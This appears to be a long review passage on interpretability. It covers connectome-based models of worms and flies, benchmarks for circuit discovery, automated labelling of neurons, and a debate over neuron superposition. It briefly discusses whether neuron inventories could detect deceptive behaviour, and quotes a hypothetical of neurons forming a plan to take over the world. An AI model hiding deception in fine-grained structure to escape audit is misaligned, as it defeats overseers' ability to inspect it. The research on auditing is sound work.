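The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists can recognise each one in every animal. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the neurons' connections, reconstructed from electron micrographs. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) noted that early reconstructions left a major gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord. They thought a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but perhaps not sufficient.

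Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons in the worm's head. They used worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when calcium levels rise, which is a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or indirectly.

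The wiring partly predicted which neurons affected one another. Directly connected neurons were more likely to do so, and the likelihood fell as the shortest path between two neurons grew longer. However, a large fraction of directly connected pairs met a separate statistical standard for having no functional connection.

A signal can take many routes between two neurons, so comparing each pair's response with its direct connection alone is an incomplete test of the wiring map. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts for the strengths of connections and gene expression for their signs (whether they excite or inhibit). Pairs with a large simulated response tended to respond more in the real worm, but over all pairs the R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. Choosing the best-fitting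 strengths and signs for the existing connections improved the fit, but it remained poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal outside synapses, by releasing molecules that drift to other cells. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all weak. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to RID, but they responded strongly. The responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that cannot release these molecules normally. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in ordinary worms and none in the mutants.

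Another difficulty was that synapse counts don't show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it overall because it also releases a peptide.

The simulation's assumed timescales and response rules may explain some of the disagreement. The modified worms were also much less active than wild ones. But the results for RID and the unresponsive connected pairs do not depend on the simulation. The measured signals also predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than either synapse counts or the simulation did. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a later simulation study, found that groups of neurons derived from the wiring differ from those in the atlas, although the study and the atlas cover different sets of neurons.

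Only some of these problems also occur in language models. A transformer has no equivalent of drifting molecules, because everything that passes between its components during a calculation goes through operations that researchers can inspect. But missing connection strengths and signs are a problem for any diagram that shows only which parts connect.

### Predicting fly vision from wiring and a task

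Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) had much more success in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, using the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. Because cells of the same type share their settings, the network has only 734 adjustable parameters: the time constant and resting voltage of each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse between each connected pair of types. They took the signs of the connections from data on neurotransmitters and receptors.

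They then trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, without showing it any recordings from flies. They repeated the training 50 times, selected the ten models that did the task best and compared their activity with the results of 26 published studies. For 32 of the cell types, biologists knew whether the cells respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells, the fly's well-known motion detectors, are sensitive to direction.

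Accurate predictions required both the wiring and training on the task. Models with the full wiring and random settings predicted preferences for light or dark accurately but motion sensitivity poorly. Trained models that had only the connections between cell types, without the detail of individual neurons, predicted activity poorly. Lappalainen and colleagues conclude that neither a circuit's wiring nor its task alone determines its mechanism.

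Other attempts to infer function from the fly's wiring also bring in outside knowledge. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the wiring to predict that six cell types help the fly see shapes, and left experimental tests to later work. In *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, Yin and Cardona (2026) gave a language model each cell type's connections and published descriptions of what other cells do, but withheld the published function of the cell type itself. The inferred function resembled the published one more than it resembled the functions of other cells. When they also withheld the other cells' functions and disguised their names, the resemblance fell for 77% of the cell types. Similarity between two texts is a loose measure of accuracy, but the drop suggests that much of the method's success came from what biologists already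 knew about other cells.

### When the real wiring does better than shuffled wiring

Researchers often argue that wiring matters by showing that a model with an animal's real wiring outperforms one with shuffled wiring. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu (2026) points out that the result can depend on how researchers set unmeasured quantities, such as each cell's excitability. They usually adjust these until the real-wiring model works, then give the shuffled model the same settings. Liu compared this practice with tuning each model separately, and with tuning each separately within the range that independent measurements allow.

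The usual practice favours the real wiring even if wiring makes no difference. Some settings suit one network by luck, and a researcher who keeps only the settings in which the real-wiring model scores well keeps that model's lucky settings but not the other's. If the two networks' scores follow the same bell curve, the expected bias is

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

where σ is the spread of the scores, ρ is the correlation between the two networks' scores, and λ is a factor that grows as the researcher keeps fewer settings. To measure the bias, Liu compared shuffled networks with one another and labelled one of each pair "real". The "real" network came out ahead on average for all six types of shuffle, by between 0.015 and 0.18, although one of the smaller margins could have been chance.

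Liu tested models of two fly circuits in this way. The mushroom body learns which odours to approach or avoid, and the head-direction circuit tracks which way the fly is facing. The table shows how much better the real wiring did than a version with the named feature scrambled.

| Feature of the real wiring | Settings tuned on the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Separate tuning within measured limits |
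|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Which odour cells connect to which output cells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Connections of the head-direction circuit | +0.72 | +0.61 | no measurements available |

The head-direction result is the clearest evidence that wiring affects what a circuit does. The circuit stores a direction as a peak of activity on a ring of neurons. The peak persisted in darkness in 42% of 400 settings with the real wiring, but never when the connections were randomly rewired with each neuron keeping its number of inputs and outputs.

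The result for the connections from odour cells to output cells was less stable. The real wiring did better than shuffled wiring when one subtype of odour cell made up less than about 15% of the active cells, and worse when the share exceeded about 22%. Imaging suggests the share is about 44%. Near that value, the model with real wiring learned adequately in only one of 120 settings, while a shuffled version did so in 34% of them. Because flies do learn odours, the likelier explanation is that the model leaves something out or that its learning task does not match the conditions of the imaging, and Liu does not conclude that the fly has bad wiring.

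Liu also used the 50 trained models that Lappalainen and colleagues released. Liu mirrored every connection in one version, which amounts to rotating the visual system by 180 degrees, and shuffled the spatial pattern of the connections in another, which destroyed information. With a readout adjusted to match, the mirrored network performs almost as well as the original. But when both versions inherited the original's settings and readout, the mirrored network did worse than the shuffled one in all 50 models, even though its wiring is nearly equivalent to the original's. The order stayed the same in the five models that Liu retrained for 20,000 steps.

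This leaves open how much the real wiring helps with the motion task itself, but it does not undermine the main result of Lappalainen and colleagues, who trained their reduced-wiring models separately and judged them by how well they matched recordings. Liu did not train the altered wirings from scratch, and an attempt to retrain the real wiring ended with a larger error than most of the released models had.

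### Fifty models with the same wiring

The 50 released models have identical connections and differ only in their trained settings, so comparing them can show how much the wiring leaves undetermined. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) silenced the T4 and T5 cells in each model and tested whether it still reported the direction of motion correctly in eight clips. Forty models remained correct on at most two clips, while two remained correct on six. Silencing the cells also removed some of the readout's direct inputs, so the test does not isolate the circuit's role, but it does show that models with the same wiring can depend on these cells to different degrees.

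The models also often got the preferred directions of the T4 and T5 subtypes wrong. Only 190 of 400 preferred directions (eight subtypes in 50 models) were within 45 degrees of the direction measured in real flies, where chance would give about 100. The models with the best scores on the motion task did somewhat better. An anatomical map and a good task score are therefore not enough to trust the mechanism in any one model.

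Knowledge of the anatomy was still useful. Dhawan switched off every cell type outside the known motion pathways and tested whether T4 and T5 kept the directional tuning they had in the full model. Only four of the 50 models preserved it in at least six of the eight subtypes. But when the cell types left on were a random set of the same size, which also included T4, T5 and the early visual cells, no subtype kept its tuning in 989 of 1,000 draws. The known pathways contained much of what the tuning depended on, but usually not enough to preserve it by themselves.

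Dhawan next removed each of the 604 type-to-type connections in turn in ten of the models, which gave the exact effect of every single removal. Measurements this complete are rarely available for a large language model. Dhawan then built circuits from the connections with the largest effects and set everything else to zero. These circuits needed a median of 320 connections to reproduce the model's behaviour on most of the clips. The individual effects did not show which connections were sufficient together.

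Much smaller circuits seemed to work when Dhawan replaced each removed connection's signal with its average over the same clip instead of with zero. A search found sufficient circuits in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of these circuits contained a path from the light-sensitive cells to the readout. The rest could not have processed the image by themselves. They succeeded because the replacement averages still carried information about the clip, so a high faithfulness score can come from the ablation method rather than the circuit.

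Dhawan also trained ordinary image-processing networks on the same task. Under some conditions, both these networks and the fly models reproduced an illusion known in flies, in which motion seems to reverse when the contrast flips at every step. Reproducing the illusion is therefore poor evidence that a model works the way a fly does. The ordinary networks differed from the fly models in much more than wiring, so the comparison cannot show what the wiring contributed.

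### Transformers built around a known algorithm

In the fly models, researchers know the wiring but not the algorithm. With a tool called Tracr, they can build a transformer from an algorithm they already know. They write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and Tracr converts it directly into weights, without training. For example, a program might compute, at every position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. The researchers know which attention heads and feedforward blocks in the resulting model carry out each step.

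*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains why these models are poor test subjects. Most of their weights and activations are zero, no two features share dimensions through superposition, and the task occupies only a small part of the network. A method might find the right components only because almost nothing else is active.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that contain a known algorithm but have weights more like those of ordinary models. To make them, Gupta and colleagues took the algorithm's steps from Tracr programs in 85 cases and from a simplified circuit for indirect object identification in the other. They assigned each step to particular components of a new transformer and then trained it with three penalties:

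- The first applies when the transformer gives a wrong answer in normal use.
- The second applies when an interchange intervention on a step's assigned components changes the output differently from the same intervention on the algorithm.
- The third applies when an interchange intervention on any other component changes the output from the correct answer.

The third penalty is their addition to an earlier method. Without it, a network can pass every test on its assigned components and still use others. For example, a network with three parts might be meant to compute 3x + 2 with only one of them. It can reach perfect accuracy and respond correctly to interventions on that part while the other two still influence the answer. In their experiments, components outside the intended circuit often had large effects without the penalty and much smaller effects with it.

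Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until the intervention tests gave perfect scores on validation data. A perfect score is stronger evidence here than it was for the flexible alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, because Gupta and colleagues fixed the assignment first and then trained the network to fit it. The score still covers only inputs like those used in training. On other inputs, components left out of the assignment may start to matter.

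Gupta and colleagues used these models to compare five methods for finding circuits automatically. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, recovered the planted circuits significantly better than a method that learns which whole components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had worked out by hand had shown a less clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, performed poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several intermediate points performed almost as well as ACDC.

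There is some evidence that these results apply beyond the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on 11 tasks and ablated the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds. The resulting changes in accuracy followed those of the InterpBench models more closely than those of the Tracr models.

But the benchmark models are easier to analyze than a language model. Each performs a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The one for indirect object identification has six layers of four heads, with a whole layer for each step. Most importantly, training discouraged every route outside the planted circuit, so that circuit is the one intended answer. Ordinary training applies no such penalty and can leave backup routes, or several circuits that each suffice. Missing the planted circuit therefore means failing an easy test, but a method that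 finds it may still do poorly when routes overlap.

The ranking of methods may also differ between test systems. Edge attribution patching did badly on InterpBench, but in Dhawan's fly models it estimated the effects of single connections better than a gradient-averaging method did, with an average rank correlation with the true effects of 0.87 against about 0.48. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different versions of gradient averaging and different measures of success. Dhawan's result also depended on matching edge attribution patching to the experiment's replacement signal. When the method was set up for removed connections to be set to zero but the experiment replaced them with averages, its correlation fell to 0.13.

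## Inventories of neurons and features

Gupta and colleagues knew what each component of their benchmark models was for because they had assigned the steps themselves. Nobody assigns steps to the components of ordinary language models, so researchers often start by listing a model's neurons or features and labelling each one. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and a sparse autoencoder can add tens of thousands of features. People cannot label that many by hand, so researchers have other language models write the labels and then score them automatically.

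### Making and scoring a label

To label a neuron or feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and record the activation on each token. They collect the passages with the strongest activations and ask a language model what those passages have in common. If a feature is most active on "arsenic", "cyanide" and "hemlock", the answer might be "names of poisons".

They then test whether the description predicts activation on other passages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three such tests:

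- Simulation: a language model reads the description and guesses the part's activation on each token. The score depends on the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.
- Detection: a language model reads the description and picks out the passages that contain activating tokens.
- Fuzzing: some tokens in each passage are marked, and a language model decides whether they are the ones that activate the part.

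OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023, but it takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use the other two methods. They often report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the judging model rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

The score for a feature's description depends on the negative examples. If a feature responds to all chemical names, the description "names of poisons" could still score well when the negative examples are passages about football and cooking. Passages about table salt and aspirin would show that the description is too narrow.

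Even a perfect score would not show how a neuron or feature affects the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so a reader would learn little from it about what would happen without the neuron.

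### Neurons with several meanings

Labels can also change with the text researchers use to find them. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, and found that a neuron could appear to represent different concepts in different datasets. The examples that activated the neuron most strongly in any single dataset had made it look simpler than it was.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores each concept as its own pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. "Dog" sets the first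 neuron to 0.5 and the second to 0, while "apple" sets them to 1 and 0.5. The drawback is that concepts can interfere with each other. For example, "dog" and "heart" together might produce the pattern for "apple".

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts, one that raises both neurons' activations and another that raises the first's and lowers the second's. Both neurons would respond to both concepts even though there are only as many concepts as neurons.

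OpenAI's 2023 project used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, but only about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable even by its most generous measure. Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) then tested each label as two claims: that the neuron activates on all and only the text that refers to a concept, and that the model uses the neuron to process that concept. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons produced little or no evidence that the model used them as the labels implied.

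Such results led many researchers to label the features of sparse autoencoders instead. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva report that these features often do poorly in causal evaluations too, and propose groups of neurons as the unit of analysis.

### Good scores on untrained models

Heap and colleagues asked whether a good score shows that a feature reflects something the model learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of each model with random weights. The first version was the model before training. For the second, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They made the third the same way but kept the trained vectors for converting tokens into activations and back.

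They also included a control in which labelling should fail. It used the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the model received a different input for each occurrence of "poison". They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote and judged the labels.

| Version of the model | Does a token keep the same starting vector? | Are the layers trained? | Fuzzing score | Range of tokens that activate a typical feature |
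|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | Yes | High | Widens in later layers |
| Random weights | Yes | No | Often close to the trained model's | Narrow |
| Control | No | Yes | Near chance | Wide throughout |

The scores for the trained and random versions were much closer to each other than to the control's. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, their curves overlapped. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which may explain why an earlier comparison of one-layer transformers found a clear difference between trained and random weights. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations showed a broadly similar pattern.

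The labels on the random models' features can be correct. If "poison" always starts as the same vector, random layers turn it into a consistent pattern in similar contexts, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. The label "responds to the word poison" then describes the feature correctly, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything about poison.

The control rules out one worry, that the judging model gives high scores to any label at all. It does not separate learned features from those that merely track words. For that, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

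H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A feature that responds only to "poison" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but not in those of the random models, where most features still responded to only one or a few tokens.

High entropy is not sufficient evidence of an abstract concept either, since the control had high entropy throughout. A feature is more likely to be something the model learned if it has both an accurate label and activity spread over many tokens, although neither measure shows that the model uses the feature. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from randomised models.

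### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. He had helped describe the cat-and-car neuron in 2020 and had started OpenAI's labelling project. He thinks most neurons have one main job, and that poor tools and poorly designed networks made them look less specialized than they are. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

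He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it responds to V-shaped flames too, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The lack of response to the dobermann is evidence against a neuron for animal faces in general, which ought to respond to it.

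The new description is compatible with the old one. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The shape could explain why the two share a neuron, but a researcher predicting the neuron's activity might still need to know that it responds to both.

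Cammarata's broader explanation is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training, each growing out of an earlier one. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. On the superposition account, by contrast, a network that runs out of neurons puts unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely interfere, so a researcher who knew one of the neuron's uses could infer almost nothing about the others.

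The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when a network has too little capacity, and Cammarata tested this on image models. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. He did not find neurons that combined unrelated concepts. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he judged that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

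He also withdraws the example that introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2020, he and his colleagues described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure they described.

This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, but it does not rule out superposition in language models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the feedforward neurons. She argues that compression is more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, neurons could be fairly easy to label even though features in the stream still overlap.

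### The audits of language models

Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have just one main meaning. The sampling margin of error is about four percentage points, so the result depends less on which neurons were drawn than on how he decided what counts as one meaning.

His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, counted neuron poles instead of neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole with its own strongest examples. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The share of neurons with a single job is lower if some neurons have different jobs at their two poles. Even the share whose poles have one main job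 each would be only 81% if the two poles were independent.

The newsletter thezvi warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The model, the tools, the unit and the definition of success all changed. Comparing the two audits of GPT-2 XL keeps the model the same, but the tools and the definition of success still differ.

Cammarata acknowledges how much the numbers depend on his choices. Qwen's Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, so the number of functions he counts for it depends on which activations he ignores as too weak. In the sets he has studied most closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only their strong activations, but he describes those samples as relatively small. He asks readers to treat any such score as a rough guide.

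A determined reader may also find a common theme in almost any list. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded, and so did the Bengali when translated. Others can check a link this specific, but many themes are vaguer. The percentages would be easier to interpret beside the same labeller's results on random mixtures of text.

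### The companion paper

A description that predicts new activations is less open to this criticism. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each token.

Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups on each forward pass. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted each neuron's uses into a small number of modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

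Tigges and colleagues tested AI agents' descriptions of the neurons in several ways. In one test, a judging model that read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages and the judge misclassifies 5% of both the activating and the non-activating passages, it would correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its selections would be right.

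Another test provides better evidence of causal relevance. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the missing activations with ones a language model had simulated from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage they estimated was reversible. The descriptions therefore captured much of what the rest of the model used from those neurons, which correlation scores cannot show. Tigges and colleagues also used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens, so the descriptions hold for at least some text outside the sample.

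These results mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the third, and that descriptions work best in those ranges. A rare behaviour could still change a lot when average loss rises only slightly, and many behaviours that matter for safety are rare.

Sparsity also varies across models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Neurons in large models may be easier to label, but a complete account of one prediction would involve many more neurons.

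### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports harsher judgements from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

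Cammarata thinks that little depends on where people draw the line around one meaning, and cares more about why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for his argument about superposition but less satisfactory for an audit, because a neuron labelled "do it yourself" would still activate on "iy", which someone relying on the label would not expect. Shone and Dunlap offer some reassurance. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute different concepts on different occasions, as long as the context separates them.

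Nanda also doubts that labels for individual neurons can guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example reported by Hindustan Times, he says a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be accurate without revealing the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups, and finding the pairs that matter requires measuring their combined effects.

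The essay contains a partial answer to Nanda, although Cammarata did not write it as a reply. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved entry limits what the others can be. As researchers label more of the network, the label proposed for a neuron has to fit with the neurons that feed into that neuron and those that use its output. He suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most.

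The crossword argument is plausible as a way to catch bad labels. If a neuron labelled "socks" received most of its input from neurons labelled "tax law", somebody should recheck the label. But this check uses the connections between neurons, so it goes beyond an inventory. Correct labels on both inputs of the two-input unit would still not be enough to tell whether it computes OR or AND.

Cammarata seems to accept part of this. In a passage that Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes, he describes neurons as a kind of control flow and suggests asking what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. Lists of activating text do not show this, but it is addressed by tracing how neurons affect one another and by ablating them, the methods that produced the best results in the companion paper.

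### From labels to safety claims

An inventory mainly supports claims that a feature is present in a network. If a component's label predicts its activation on new text, including difficult negative examples, researchers have good reason to say that the component responds to what the label describes. Such labels can be useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

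Showing that a neuron contributes to a model's output requires an intervention. Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons' outputs to steer models, with results about as good as those of trained methods, and Tigges and colleagues restored lost performance with simulated activations. In both cases the labels helped researchers choose or describe the neurons, but the evidence that the neurons affect the output came from changing their activations. Huang and colleagues' results show why this test is necessary, since many high-confidence labels for GPT-2 XL neurons failed it.

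The gap is wider for mechanisms. When Shone and Dunlap tried to make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a list of their labels would be readable but would not show which combinations are enough to produce the answer. Predicting a neuron's activation on new text is also not enough to predict the model's behaviour there, because that behaviour depends on all the other active neurons too.

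An inventory gives the weakest support to claims of absence. Some parts have no good label, and the scores mostly concern strong activations. A dangerous behaviour may also have no entry of its own. Cammarata expects the building blocks of deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure than the word "deception" suggests, and expects researchers to find that structure only by looking at them in detail. An auditor could therefore search a complete inventory for "deception" and find no match, even though it lists all the neurons that produce the behaviour.

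## Behaviour derived from the weights

A network's weights fully specify how its neurons combine, which labels for the neurons leave out. In a few small models, researchers have worked out from the weights what the model will do, with little or no experimentation. These models provide the best support for the idea that a structural description can be enough.

### Attention heads as pairs of tables

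Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers that have attention heads but no feedforward blocks. They started with a model that has no layers, only an embedding matrix W_E, which turns the current token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix W_U, which turns that vector into a score for each possible next token. The product W_U W_E is a table of these scores for every current token, so anyone can look up the model's behaviour without running it.

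A layer of attention heads adds one term per head. If t_now is the current token and t_j is the token at position j, the scores are

logits = W_U W_E t_now + Σ_heads Σ_j A_j (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j

Here W_OV is the product of the head's output and value matrices, and A_j is the share of the head's attention that goes to position j. The table W_U W_OV W_E, called the OV circuit, gives a token's effect on the prediction if the head attends to it. The attention shares come from a second table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, called the QK circuit. It combines the query and key matrices and gives a raw attention score for every pair of tokens. Both formulas leave out the effects of position.

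Suppose the current token is "in" and the word "keep" appeared earlier. If the QK table has a large entry for "in" and "keep", and the OV table has a large entry from "keep" to "mind", the head makes "mind" more likely as the next token, completing "keep … in mind".

The same structure also predicts mistakes, because the OV table does not depend on the current token. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables. These predictions can be made without an experiment, but they concern one head's contribution, which other terms in the sum could outweigh.

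With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so people need summaries, which reintroduce uncertainty. To find heads that copy tokens, Elhage and colleagues checked whether the eigenvalues of each head's OV table were mostly positive, as they tend to be when tokens raise their own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied tokens. But the researchers warn that a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

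In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can also use the output of first-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that draws mostly on the previous token, so each position holds information about the token before it. Some second-layer heads, which they named induction heads, use that information to continue repeated text. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier and the current token is "Mr", an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Mr" and copies it.

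This mechanism requires a QK table that matches identical tokens and an OV table that copies them, and the induction heads' eigenvalues fitted both requirements. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where word statistics don't help. By this stage, however, Elhage and colleagues were relying on more than the weights. They examined attention patterns on real text and used an ablation to check that they could ignore longer paths in which one head passes on information that another has moved.

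Feedforward blocks are a greater obstacle. They hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and researchers cannot multiply their matrices out into a table because the blocks are nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, in that the algorithm is clear but has too much detail for anyone to keep in mind.

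### An algorithm for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with a feedforward block to add two numbers modulo 113, and worked out the algorithm it learned. In this arithmetic, the count returns to zero at 113, as the hours on a clock do at 12. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly, a delayed generalisation known as grokking.

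The trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. The embedding matrix converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency.
2. The attention and feedforward layers combine the two inputs using trigonometric identities, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.
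4. The network adds up the results for five frequencies. A wrong answer may score nearly 1 at one frequency, but it scores worse at others.

Two of these steps are visible in the weights. The embedding matrix had sizeable components at only six of 56 frequencies, and later layers used five of them. The matrix that connects the neurons to the logits was almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

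Nanda and colleagues also needed the neurons' activations to establish the step in between. Along the ten directions that the output matrix reads, the expected trigonometric functions explained 93% to 98% of the variation. Ablations supported the whole account. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. Although the weights suggested the mechanism, the evidence for it also includes observed activations and ablations.

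The same mathematics appears in other kinds of network. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) presents an architecture simple enough that people can derive by hand the weights that solve the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image-generating model that learned addition from pictures.

### The Clock and the Pizza

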